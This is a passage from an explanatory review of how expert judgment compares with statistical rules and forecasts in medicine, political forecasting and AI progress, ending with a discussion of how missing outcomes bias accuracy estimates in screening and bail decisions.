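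| Patients | Method | Suspects a clot if | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7,940 | Doctors | Estimate is 15% or more | 69% | 70% |
| 7,940 | Wells rule | Score is 2 or more | 68% | 72% |
| 8,138 | Doctors | Estimate is 15% or more | 71% | 69% |
| 8,138 | PERC rule | Any of 8 items is present | 96% | 25% |

The doctors and the Wells rule did almost equally well. PERC (Pulmonary Embolism Rule-out Criteria) rules out a clot only if none of its eight criteria applies, such as being 50 or older or having a fast heartbeat. PERC missed about 25 of the 561 clots in its study, while the doctors missed about 163, but it also raised about 5,700 false alarms, compared with about 2,350 for the doctors. That is about 24 extra false alarms for each extra clot found.

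Would the doctors have matched PERC if the researchers had set a lower cut-off for their estimates? A rough calculation suggests so. Suppose that levels of suspicion follow one bell curve among patients with a clot and another of the same width among patients without. Each row of the table then implies an AUC, the measure of discrimination for which guessing scores 0.5:

AUC = Φ((z(sensitivity) + z(specificity)) / √2)

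Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point, and z converts a share back into a point. All four rows give an AUC between 0.76 and 0.78. On this assumption, if doctors had set their cut-off low enough to catch 96% of the clots, they would have cleared about 24% of the patients without one, and PERC cleared 25%. Most of the apparent difference between PERC and the doctors would then come from the cut-off. Real doctors may do worse, because the calculation assumes they can tell a 2% risk from a 5% risk.

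How a rule compares with doctors also depends on where researchers set its cut-off. One rule for sore throats in children had a sensitivity of 99% and a specificity of 5% with a strict cut-off, and a sensitivity of 18% and a specificity of 97% with a lenient one. The doctors had a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 60%. In the review's tally, the strict version counts as missing a similar share of disease to the doctors and the lenient version as missing more, although the rule and the children are the same.

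Cowley, Farewell and colleagues (2019), in *Methodological standards for the development and evaluation of clinical prediction rules*, call such a cut-off a decision threshold and explain that it should balance likely benefit against likely harm. Suppose a missed clot is k times as bad as an unnecessary test, and the patient has a probability p of having one. Clearing the patient has an expected cost of p × k, and testing has an expected cost of 1 − p. Testing is therefore the better choice when:

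p > 1 / (1 + k)

A threshold of 15% makes sense if a missed clot is about 6 times as bad as an unnecessary test, but the threshold should be 2% if a missed clot is 50 times as bad. Using PERC on everyone in the study instead of the doctors' estimates would be worthwhile only if a missed clot were more than 24 times as bad as an unnecessary test.

*Guidelines for the Initial Assessment of Respiratory Distress in the Emergency Department* recommends PERC only for patients in whom doctors already think a clot is very unlikely. Doctors therefore use their own judgment to decide which patients the rule applies to.

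The Wells rule depends on judgment even more directly. It gives 3 points if the doctor thinks a clot is the most likely diagnosis, which is enough on its own to pass the cut-off of 2 in the table. *Risk Stratification in Cardiovascular Medicine for Prognostic Assessment and Therapeutic Decision‐Making* lists this item as a weakness because doctors may answer it differently. The doctors and the Wells rule nearly tied, but that comparison is partly between doctors and themselves because the rule includes the doctor's opinion.

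Some differences reflect how well doctors and scores tell patients apart, not just where the threshold is set. The revised Geneva score for lung clots does not include the doctor's judgment. In a study of 1,038 patients, its sensitivity was 89%, almost the same as the doctors' 90%, but its specificity was only 33%, compared with their 58%. The doctors were better at telling the patients apart, since they correctly ruled out a clot in far more of the patients without one and detected about the same share of clots.

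Doctors' threshold for ordering a test can also shift when their decision has consequences. In a study of 647 people with ankle injuries, doctors thought that 62% did not need an X-ray, and they missed only 1 of 41 fractures. Using the Ottawa Ankle Rules, a common checklist, would have caught just as many fractures but ruled out an X-ray for only 24% of patients. But the doctors probably knew that every patient would get an X-ray, so a wrong answer could do no harm. In a French randomized trial where doctors decided who got an X-ray, they ordered one for 99.6% of patients without the rules and 79% with them.

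A diagnostic rule can improve care even if doctors are just as good as the rule at recognizing the disease. Sanders, Rathbone and colleagues (2017), in *Systematic review of the effects of care*, found 27 randomized trials comparing care with and without diagnostic rules. In five trials on sore throats, rules reduced antibiotic prescriptions by about 14%. Few of the 27 trials reported whether patients ended up healthier.

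### Why the older studies were harder on professionals

In the meta-analysis by Grove and colleagues, formulas outperformed professionals far more often than the reverse. Part of the contrast with medicine comes from how researchers count errors. Many of the older studies reported a hit rate, which treats every error alike. In the leg-clot study, for example, the points score had a hit rate of about 75% across 165 patients, compared with about 55% for the doctors. But its advantage came entirely from fewer false alarms, and it missed 8 clots that the doctors caught, so a hospital might well prefer the doctors.

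The medical rules also faced a harder test, because Sanders and colleagues accepted a rule only if researchers had tried it on patients other than those used to develop it. This difference probably explains only a little of the contrast, since the formulas in the hiring studies kept most of their lead in predicting job performance after a correction for testing formulas on the same people used to develop them.

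Doctors also see the patient in person, so they can notice gray skin, labored breathing or an odd detail in the patient's story, while a rule uses only a few items. Extra information can't be the whole explanation, because it didn't help the college counselors who interviewed their students. The details a doctor notices may be more useful because the disease often causes them, while a student's manner in an interview may have little to do with later grades.

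Bonadia, Cacciamani Fanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Risk of Early ICU Admission or Death at Emergency Department Triage*, point out that staff who use clinical rules every day may absorb them into their own judgment. A doctor who has calculated hundreds of Wells scores probably looks for the same signs without the form. If that doctor's judgment is as accurate as the rule, this doesn't show that the rule was useless.

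### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Bonadia and colleagues studied nurses' predictions rather than doctors' diagnoses, but their comparison was far larger than any in the earlier reviews. They used records of 361,927 visits to an emergency department in Rome, where a nurse had assigned each patient an urgency level. They grouped these levels into three and compared them with five warning scores based on measurements such as heart rate and blood pressure. The outcome to be predicted was death or admission to intensive care within 24 hours, which happened in 1.17% of visits.

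The nurses had an AUC of 0.872. The best score, ViEWS, had an AUC of 0.875, which was not a statistically significant difference. The other four scores had lower AUCs than the nurses. The nurses gave their top urgency level to 59.5% of the patients who died or needed intensive care. At a cut-off that identified almost exactly the same share of these patients, ViEWS produced about 21,500 false alarms, compared with about 12,500 for the nurses.

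But the nurses may have influenced part of the outcome. A patient whom a nurse marks as an emergency gets attention sooner and may be more likely to enter intensive care as a result. This could explain why the nurses beat every score at predicting intensive care but did worse than most of them at predicting death. The results also fit Bonadia and colleagues' explanation that nurses look for patients whom urgent treatment could help, rather than those most likely to die.

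Surgeons did less well when they had to predict complications and deaths. *Predictive accuracy of surgeon gestalt for adverse postoperative outcomes* (Yang, Mullan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 34 studies with 33,657 patients. ("Gestalt" means an overall impression.) Nine studies compared surgeons' predictions of death after an operation with risk scores. In all nine, at least one score was better than the surgeons at distinguishing patients who died from those who survived, usually by a small margin (0.05 AUC on average). Six studies allowed a comparison of predicted and actual deaths, and in five of them surgeons predicted between 1.5 and 2.2 times as many deaths as occurred.

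This result is closer to those of the older psychology studies, perhaps because the question is also more similar. A lung clot is already there when the doctor examines the patient, while a death three weeks after surgery also depends on later events. Yang and colleagues caution that some researchers tested a score on the same patients they had used to build it, and that some surgeons saw only a written summary of the case. In five of seven studies, scores were better than surgeons at distinguishing patients who would have complications from those who wouldn't, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

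Researchers have also begun to compare doctors with language models. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), published in *Science* in April 2026, includes a test based on real emergency patients in Boston. Two doctors and OpenAI's o1-preview worked from the written records of 76 patients at three stages of care, according to Smithsonian Magazine. The model gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of cases, compared with 55% for the doctors, according to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026). OpenAI has since released much stronger models.

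Two other doctors scored the answers without knowing which came from the model (Fortune, 2026). That prevents favoritism but leaves some room for opinion about what counts as "nearly correct". In *Performance evaluation of large language models*, a Chinese study of 154 emergency patients, the best model, DeepSeek-V3, got the main diagnosis right in 90.0% of cases, compared with 77.5% for 15 junior doctors. The Boston doctors, at least, had only the records, so they couldn't use anything they would have noticed by examining the patient.

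## How well do political and policy experts forecast?

Political experts forecast slightly better than chance and much better than students, but simple projections of past trends are usually more accurate than the experts. Forecasting politics is more like a surgeon predicting whether a patient will die after an operation than like a doctor diagnosing a disease, because the fall of a government may depend on events that haven't happened yet.

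### Tetlock's 284 experts

Tetlock ran a series of forecasting tournaments from 1984 to 2003 and published the results in his 2005 book, *Expert Political Judgment*. Tetlock's *Defining and Assessing Good Judgment* reports that 284 experts made about 28,000 predictions. The experts included government officials, professors and journalists, and their politics ranged from Marxist to libertarian. Collins notes in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that they typically had a doctorate and about 12 years of experience.

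Each question had three possible outcomes. For example, experts judged whether a government would lose ground at the next election, hold its position or strengthen it, and whether economic growth would be below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or higher. They divided ten points among the outcomes, so six points meant a probability of 60%. Tetlock scored each expert's calibration and discrimination separately.

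The experts barely outscored a strategy of giving every outcome a one-in-three chance, which commentators call the "chimp". They easily beat the Berkeley undergraduates, but they did worse than simple rules that projected the recent past forward, and much worse than statistical models that predicted each figure from its own earlier values and those of related figures. More experienced experts did no better than less experienced ones, and specialists did about as well outside their field as inside it. Experts who appeared often in the media tended to do worse than their less famous colleagues.

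Tetlock rejects a crude but common reading of the study, that experts are no better than chimps throwing darts. In 80,000 Hours' *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes*, he calls it a "somewhat dangerous misreading" to use the book as a reason for ignoring expert opinion on Brexit.

The "chimp" is also a tougher opponent than it sounds, because it doesn't throw darts. Someone who threw a dart and staked everything on the outcome it hit would be completely certain and usually wrong. Spreading the probability evenly avoids that. The table shows average penalties for some hypothetical forecasters, adding up the squared gaps for all three outcomes as in Brier's original score:

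| Forecaster | Favorite is right | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Dart-thrower: 100% on one outcome | 1 time in 3 | 1.33 |
| Bold expert: 80% on the favorite, 10% on each of the others | 1 time in 2 | 0.76 |
| "Chimp": equal probabilities | no favorite | 0.67 |
| Modest expert: 50% on the favorite, 25% on each of the others | 1 time in 2 | 0.63 |

The two experts are equally knowledgeable, and both pick the right outcome far more often than chance. The bold one still scores worse than the chimp, only because of overconfidence. Overconfidence was one of Tetlock's main findings, so his experts' near-tie with the chimp doesn't mean they knew almost nothing.

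The economist Bryan Caplan, whose argument Collins summarizes, adds that Tetlock asked hard questions. Easy ones, such as whether the economy would grow by a million percent next year, would have widened the experts' lead over chance. That is a fair defense of their small lead over chance, but it doesn't explain why extrapolation beat them on the same questions. A better defense is that the experts were answering an anonymous survey and had little reason to work hard at it.

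### Foxes and hedgehogs

Better and worse forecasters differed most clearly in how they thought. Tetlock borrowed two labels from an essay by the philosopher Isaiah Berlin: "hedgehogs" explain most things with one big idea, while "foxes" draw on many smaller ones and distrust grand theories. The foxes had better calibration and discrimination than the hedgehogs, who did especially badly on long-term forecasts in their own field.

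Foxes also learned more from surprises. If an expert states in advance how likely an event is under rival views of the world, probability theory gives how much the expert should change their mind once the event occurs. Foxes changed their minds by about 59% of that amount and hedgehogs by 19%. Hedgehogs often excused their own failed forecasts as near misses but seldom did the same for their rivals. Tetlock adjusted the scores to allow for these excuses, and hedgehogs still scored worse than foxes.

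Open-mindedness also led the foxes to assign too much total probability to detailed scenarios. Tetlock asked some experts whether Canada would break up, and their probabilities added up to 100%, as they should. When he split the question into scenarios with different election results, referendums and recessions, the probabilities added up to 158% on average and 209% among the foxes, who could imagine a plausible route to almost any outcome. Scaling the numbers back to 100% left the foxes no more accurate than the hedgehogs.

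The average of the hedgehogs' forecasts was more accurate than 95% of individual hedgehogs. It was about as accurate as the average of the foxes' forecasts, which beat only about 70% of individual foxes. Hedgehogs' big ideas often contradict each other, so their extreme errors partly cancel out when averaged.

All this is correlation. It doesn't show that a hedgehog who tried to think like a fox would forecast any better.

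### The Good Judgment Project

Tetlock's next project randomly assigned people to different conditions, so it could test what improves forecasts. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, ran a forecasting tournament from 2011 to 2015. Five research teams competed on about 500 questions, such as whether naval clashes in the East China Sea would kill more than ten people. Most questions were about events between a month and a year ahead. Kokotajlo (2019) writes in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* that the organizers chose questions for which a reasonable forecast lay between 10% and 90%.

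The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock led with the psychologist Barbara Mellers, recruited thousands of volunteers online and easily won a forecasting tournament. Its combined forecasts beat the official control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second, apparently measured as the reduction in the Brier score. Kokotajlo estimates that a middling forecaster did about as well as someone who always states 80% confidence and is right 80% of the time. For the best individuals and the project's combined forecasts, the equivalent figure was about 93%.

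Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting Tournaments*, credit four things:

| What the project did | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Recruited and kept better forecasters | About 10% of the lead over other teams |
| Trained them | About 10% better than no training |
| Had them work in teams or prediction markets | About 10% better than working alone |
| Combined forecasts with a better algorithm | A further 35% over a plain average |

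(In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as the group's probability.) These percentages have different baselines, so we can't add them up.

The training took only about an hour and covered common biases, averaging, and looking up how often similar events had happened before. Trained volunteers were more accurate in all four years. They also made more predictions per question, so some of the gain may have come from extra effort. When forecasters explained their reasoning, comparing the case with similar past ones was the only principle from the training that was associated with significantly better forecasts.

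Each year the project put its top 2% of forecasters into elite teams and called them superforecasters. About 70% of them stayed in the top 2% the following year, when luck alone would have kept about 2% there. As a group, they did not fall back toward the average, which some experts had warned would happen because they thought the superforecasters had merely been lucky. Goldberg's five best psychologists never had this kind of second test. But superforecasters also gained excellent teammates and a flattering title, and either may have hidden some decline. Stronger evidence of lasting skill comes from the whole pool of forecasters, whose accuracy in one year correlated at 0.65 with their accuracy in the next.

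### Combining forecasts

The largest gain came from combining the forecasts afterwards. The researchers averaged them, which cancels out errors in opposite directions, and the project's algorithm then moved the average further from 50%.

Tetlock uses the search for Osama bin Laden to explain why a group's combined forecast should sometimes be more confident than its members' individual forecasts. Suppose the president asks several advisers how likely it is that bin Laden is in a certain compound, and each says 70%. If they have all read the same report, the answer is about 70%. But if one relies on satellite images, another on an informant and a third on intercepted messages, their combined evidence is stronger than any one adviser's, so the answer should be higher than 70%.

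We can calculate how much stronger. Starting from even odds, evidence that justifies 70% multiplies the odds by 7/3. Three independent pieces of such evidence multiply them by (7/3)³, or about 12.7, which gives a probability of 93%. Real advisers share some of their evidence, so the right answer should lie somewhere between 70% and 93%. A standard formula for this adjustment is:

p* = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

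Here p is the average forecast and a sets how far the formula pushes it toward 0% or 100%. An a of 1 leaves the average unchanged, while an a of 2 turns 70% into 84%. Researchers can choose a by checking which value would have worked best on questions that have already resolved. Too high a value makes the group's forecast overconfident, particularly if everyone reads the same newspapers.

### Did amateurs beat intelligence analysts?

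The project's most famous result is that its top forecasters were 30% more accurate than intelligence officers with access to classified information. According to *Comparing Superforecasting and the Intelligence Community*, the figure became public in a November 2013 *Washington Post* column by David Ignatius, who cited a participant in the project. Tetlock repeats the figure with the word "reportedly".

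The best available comparison of superforecasters with intelligence analysts uses a prediction market inside the intelligence agencies, where analysts traded on some of the same questions. In the tournament's third year, the project's combined forecasts were 34.7% more accurate than this market. But those forecasts came from thousands of ordinary volunteers as well as the superforecasters, so the figure doesn't measure how superforecasters alone compare with analysts.

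The project also combined its forecasts with a tuned algorithm, while the agencies used a market. Kokotajlo quotes an estimate that the project beat the analysts' market by 25% or 30%. Superforecasters beat the project's own market of ordinary volunteers by about the same margin, which suggests the two markets were roughly equally accurate. The analysts might have closed much of the gap if someone had picked out their best forecasters and applied the same algorithm.

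It is also unclear how well the market represents analysts' normal work. An earlier study concluded that the market was more accurate than traditional intelligence reports. In that study, five outside analysts had to infer probabilities from the reports' wording, after giving their own forecasts on the same questions. Mandel (2019) disputes the conclusion in *Too soon to tell*. Friedman and Zeckhauser point out in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable* that the agencies did not systematically score their estimates, so the agencies' own records couldn't settle the matter.

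*Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (Leech and Yagudin, 2022) reviewed the research and found strong evidence that superforecasters beat the general public and simple models, but surprisingly little evidence that they beat experts in the relevant field. Even a tie would be notable, because the superforecasters were volunteers with only public information.

### Forecasts that took 25 years to resolve

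Specialists did have a clear advantage in one small study with a very long horizon. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, scored forecasts that Tetlock had collected from 13 people in 1988 and 34 people in 1997. The forecasters judged how likely countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers and back the claim with a test explosion within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged the likelihood of 40 possible border changes through secession, war or negotiation. Forecasters counted as specialists if they had worked or written on the subject, which 15 had done for nuclear weapons and 9 for borders.

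These are the Brier scores for the 25-year forecasts, where lower is better:

| | Nuclear weapons | Borders |
|---|---|---|
| Cases in which a change happened | 12% | 23% |
| Always predict "no change" | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Always predict the base rate | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Generalists | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Specialists | 0.05 | 0.15 |

Both groups beat both benchmarks, even though the base-rate forecast used the true frequency of change, which nobody could have known in advance. The nuclear specialists were also better than the generalists, but specialist knowledge made no difference on borders.

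*Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024), a reply to commentators, reports the forecasters' AUC, a measure on which guessing scores 0.5. For nuclear weapons, the specialists' AUC fell only from 0.98 for 5-year forecasts to 0.97 for 25-year forecasts, while the generalists' fell from 0.93 to 0.89. For borders, both groups' AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.75.

The political scientist Daniel Treisman suggested an explanation, which Tetlock and colleagues find convincing. A country needs certain technology and strong motives to build a nuclear bomb, and specialists know what to look for. Borders change for many local reasons, and someone who studies secession in Sudan may know little about Quebec. The individual forecasts fit this account. Specialists gave Pakistan, North Korea and India, the three countries that declared themselves nuclear powers, average probabilities of 71% to 75%, compared with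 51% to 54% from generalists. They gave lower probabilities than generalists to Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Saudi Arabia, which could perhaps have built a bomb but didn't. Specialists were slightly further off on Iran, giving it 52% compared with the generalists' 46%.

This is weak evidence for a general claim. All the successes on nuclear weapons come from three countries, two of which count twice because Tetlock asked about them in both years. The significance test also treats forecasts for the same country over 5, 10 and 25 years as separate cases, though a bomb test in year 8 settles both the 10-year and 25-year forecasts. Tetlock and colleagues list more weaknesses. The forecasters had about a minute per country, and a coarse scale made them round small probabilities to 0% or 10%, so 65% of their answers were zero. The researchers had also chosen slow-moving subjects to give long-range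 forecasts a better chance of success.

### The existential risk tournament

Experts and superforecasters tied in a larger and more recent contest, the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It had 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. They answered 172 questions about threats to humanity from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of these questions had resolved, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the scores.

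Experts forecasting in their own field and superforecasters were almost equally accurate overall. Both were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public, whose average accuracy would have put them around the 3rd percentile of the participants. Yet individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two very simple methods, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was perhaps enough to beat "no change" but not trend extrapolation. Leech and Yagudin's conclusion that superforecasters do well against simple models didn't hold for individuals here.

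The tie conceals large differences by subject. These are the average probabilities that each group gave to what actually happened on four tests of AI:

| Test | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
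| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters underestimated it by much more. Both overestimated progress on climate technology, where the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 320,000 and experts 600,000.

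The experts expected faster technical progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology. This improved their AI forecasts but made their climate technology forecasts less accurate. Their better AI forecasts may partly reflect enthusiasm for their own subject that happened to match the outcome.

The organizers had also hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose views about the distant future to trust, but participants' accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with how likely they thought various catastrophes were by 2100. Those questions may not separate good forecasters from bad ones very well, since many were about unlikely events that didn't happen. More questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts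 9%.

The older study had the same problem with its forecasts of nuclear war. Proliferation specialists gave a lower probability than generalists did to a nuclear war within 10 years, so they scored better when none occurred. But the two groups gave nearly the same estimates for 50 years (29% and 30%) and 100 years (40% and 42%), so knowing which group scored better would not change anyone's view of the longer-term risk.

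### When "no change" works

Predicting no change is hard to beat when change is rare. Suppose a tournament asks about 100 unlikely events and 2 of them happen. Answering 0% every time gives a Brier score of 0.02. A forecaster who cautiously gives each event a 15% chance scores about 0.04, which is worse. To beat the 0% forecast, a forecaster has to raise the probability for the right few events and leave the rest near zero. Someone who gave 50% to the two events that happened and 5% to the others would score below 0.01. The nuclear specialists did something like this with Pakistan and North Korea.

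Always predicting "no change" can get a good Brier score, but it doesn't help spot danger because it gives every disaster a probability of zero. Tetlock and colleagues therefore recommend the logarithmic score for catastrophes. Its penalty is −ln(p), where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. If the forecaster gave zero probability to an event that happens, the penalty is infinite, while the Brier penalty can never exceed 1.

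A forecast of "no change" does badly on fast-moving questions, even by the Brier score. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the best AI score on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026. A forecast of no change made in December 2025 would have been 54 percentage points too low within nine months.

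Extending the trend works better, but the forecaster has to decide which trend to extend. A score that rises from 2% to 4% has gained two percentage points and also doubled, so once it reaches 10%, the forecaster could predict a rise to 12% or to 20%. Todd, a writer on AI, had underestimated how often doubling is the better guide, though it can't continue forever because no score exceeds 100%. The forecaster also has to choose which period to extrapolate from. AI progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could be sure that the faster pace would last. Todd often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one, but AI progress continued at the faster pace.

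### Forecasts of AI since 2025

Todd's October 2026 review covers 18 months of AI forecasts. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, while company leaders slightly overestimated it.

| Question | Who forecast it | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score at the end of 2026 | Todd | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
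| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming) score at the end of 2026 | Todd | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | Most forecasters | 3 hours | Reached in April 2026 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue, end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024 | About 2054 | OpenAI announced a solution to a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026 |

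Todd's forecasts for the first two were higher than most people's. Todd gave AI a 7% chance of succeeding at the last by the end of 2027.

These failures are less independent than they look, because most of the questions depend on how fast AI improves in general. One wrong assumption about that pace can spoil a forecaster's answers to all of them. The ranking of groups has the same weakness. People who expected rapid progress did best on nearly every question, but would have done badly on nearly all of them if progress had stalled. Todd also chose which forecasts to grade, including some of Todd's own.

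*AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, described faster AI progress than has occurred so far. In it, AI takes over its own development within about two years. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, found that its measurable predictions were coming true at about 65% of the speed it described. They raised that figure to about 75% in July 2026. But the scenario underestimated how much the largest AI company would earn, putting it at $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

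Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected that AI would not yet have a large effect on GDP or employment. Both usually change slowly, so "no change" would have been a good forecast there too.

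## How can the outcome record itself mislead?

The outcome record can make an expert's score misleading in four common ways. The expert's decision may determine whose outcomes are observed. The judgment may change what happens. The recorded outcome may be only a proxy for the one that matters. Luck may have decided the result. Any of the first three can make a poor judge look excellent or a good one look poor, while luck mostly moves everyone's score toward chance level.

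### Patients nobody tests

Suppose a doctor examines 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have a disease. The doctor flags 200 patients as probably ill, including 70 of the 100 who have the disease. The hospital then tests everyone the doctor flagged, but only a random tenth of the rest.

| | Ill | Well | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged and tested | 70 | 130 | 200 |
| Not flagged, tested | 3 | 77 | 80 |
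| Not flagged, not tested | 27 | 693 | 720 |

A researcher who counts only the tested patients gets a sensitivity of 96% (70 of 73) and a specificity of 37% (77 of 207). The true figures are 70% and 86%. The doctor seems to miss almost nobody and to raise false alarms about most healthy people because the count leaves out the untested patients in the bottom row, who include 27 of the 30 missed cases and 693 of the 770 people the doctor rightly cleared.

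Missing-outcome bias arises when a judge's own decision determines which cases get an observed outcome. Medical researchers call it verification bias, and computer scientists call it the "selective labels" problem. It is common even in careful fields. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a review of 13 studies, found that only 7 of them checked a cancer registry for women whose mammograms had looked clear. The other 6 reported only the cancers found at screening, so they could not count the ones that screening missed.

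The statisticians Colin Begg and Robert Greenes devised the standard correction, which Arifin and Yusof (2022), in *Partial Verification Bias Correction Using Inverse Probability Bootstrap Sampling*, write out in full. It uses the tested patients to estimate how many of the untested ones are ill:

Sensitivity = F × d₁ / (F × d₁ + U × d₀)

Specificity = U × (1 − d₀) / (F × (1 − d₁) + U × (1 − d₀))

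F is the number of patients the doctor flagged, and U is the number the doctor didn't flag. Among tested patients, the share who turned out to be ill is d₁ for the flagged and d₀ for the unflagged. Here d₁ is 70/200, or 35%, and d₀ is 3/80, or 3.75%. Applying 3.75% to all 800 unflagged patients gives 30 missed cases, so the sensitivity is 70/(70 + 30), or 70%, and the specificity is 770/(130 + 770), or 86%. Each unflagged patient had a one-in-ten chance of being tested, so counting each tested one ten times gives the same answer.

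The correction assumes that, within each group, the tested patients are as likely to be ill as the untested ones. Random selection would ensure this, but doctors in ordinary practice test the unflagged patients who worry them for some other reason, and *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* warns that the correction then fails. Suppose the 80 tested patients included 10 of the 30 missed cases instead of 3. The formula would give an estimate of 100 missed cases and a sensitivity of 41%, which is further from the true 70% than the uncorrected figure of 88%.

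Even when the assumption holds, the corrected figure can depend on one or two people. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give the example of a clinic that scans 500 people for cancer. The scan looks normal in 400 of them. Of those, 40 have a biopsy anyway, and 5 have cancer. The scan's sensitivity is 91% before the correction and 57% after it. If only one of the 40 biopsies had found cancer, the corrected figure would have been 87%, because each of these biopsies represents ten people with normal scans.

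Cronin and Vickers simulated a screening study of 5,000 people in which a tenth got the definitive test. The screening test's true AUC was 0.75, but estimates corrected for the missing definitive results ranged from 0.58 to 0.86 in the middle 95% of runs. A study that gave everyone the definitive test could be about as precise with 100 people. In a published study of 435 women, researchers reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% for a cervical cancer test. Cronin and Vickers calculated that one missed case among the women examined would have lowered it to 70%.

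The best remedy is therefore to plan ahead and test a random sample of the people the judge cleared, large enough to include more than a handful of missed cases. *Beyond overall accuracy*, an article on AI that reads chest X-rays for tuberculosis, recommends this for screening programs that can't test everyone. In a survey in Lesotho, the estimated share of people with tuberculosis ranged from 0.83% to 2.72%, depending on how the researchers treated those without a test result.

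Researchers can also wait and see who falls ill, as they do with interval cancers. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study of lung scans for blood clots in which 131 patients had normal or nearly normal results. Only 57 of them had the definitive test, an X-ray of the lung arteries with injected dye, and the researchers followed the other 74 instead. This gives every patient an outcome, but the researchers determine it differently in the two groups. If a small clot dissolves unnoticed during follow-up, the study counts the scan as correct even though it missed the clot.

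### Defendants nobody releases

Bail is a harder case. American judges decide whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, and a jailed defendant cannot skip court or commit a new crime on the street. The record therefore shows these outcomes only for defendants whom judges released. Few judges would agree to fill this gap by freeing a random tenth of the defendants they consider dangerous.

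Reweighting is risky here too, because the judge sees things in the courtroom that aren't in the file. Suppose 100 defendants have identical files. The judge jails 40 who behave threateningly at the hearing and releases 60, of whom 6 commit another crime. Someone working only from the files would estimate a 10% risk for the whole group. If the judge read the 40 correctly and half of them would have reoffended, the true risk is 26%. An algorithm trained on this record would recommend releasing all 100.

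Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, found a way around part of the problem. Courts often assign cases to judges more or less at random, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. If a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict one releases 80, the algorithm can choose 10 of the lenient judge's 90 to jail. That leaves 80 released defendants, the same number as the strict judge's, and all of their outcomes are known. If fewer of them reoffend than of the strict judge's 80, the algorithm picked its extra 10 better than the strict judge did.

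This comparison doesn't require guessing what a jailed person would have done. But it only tests an algorithm that jails more people than the lenient judge, and it can't show whether any of the 10 people whom even that judge jailed were safe to release. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) examines more generally how much can be learned from differences between decision-makers.

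Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that an algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime. Those figures come from a simulation that frees some defendants whom real judges jailed, so it has to estimate how they would have behaved. I trust the direction of the result more than its size.

 

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, also accounted for the missing outcomes and reached a similar conclusion. When the judges they studied overrode an algorithm's recommendation, 90% of them did worse than the algorithm would have.

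*Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) points out that, without such a natural experiment, every method of filling in the missing outcomes relies on assumptions nobody can check. Researchers can instead report the full range of possible answers. In the 1,000-patient example, the doctor's sensitivity would be 96% if none of the 720 untested patients were ill and 9% if all of them were. A range that wide is of little use on its own, but it shows how much a precise-looking answer depends on the assumptions. *Hidden Tails* (2026) uses such ranges to work out which missing outcomes are most worth the cost of collecting.

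### Heart attacks among untested patients

A patient the doctor doesn't test can still have a heart attack, so some of the missing outcomes turn up later. *Diagnosing Physician Error with Machine Learning* (Obermeyer and Mullainathan, 2023) presents research, first published in 2022, that uses these later outcomes. Emergency doctors have to decide which patients to test for a blocked heart artery. Up to 90% of the tests find nothing useful, yet missed heart attacks remain a leading reason for malpractice claims.

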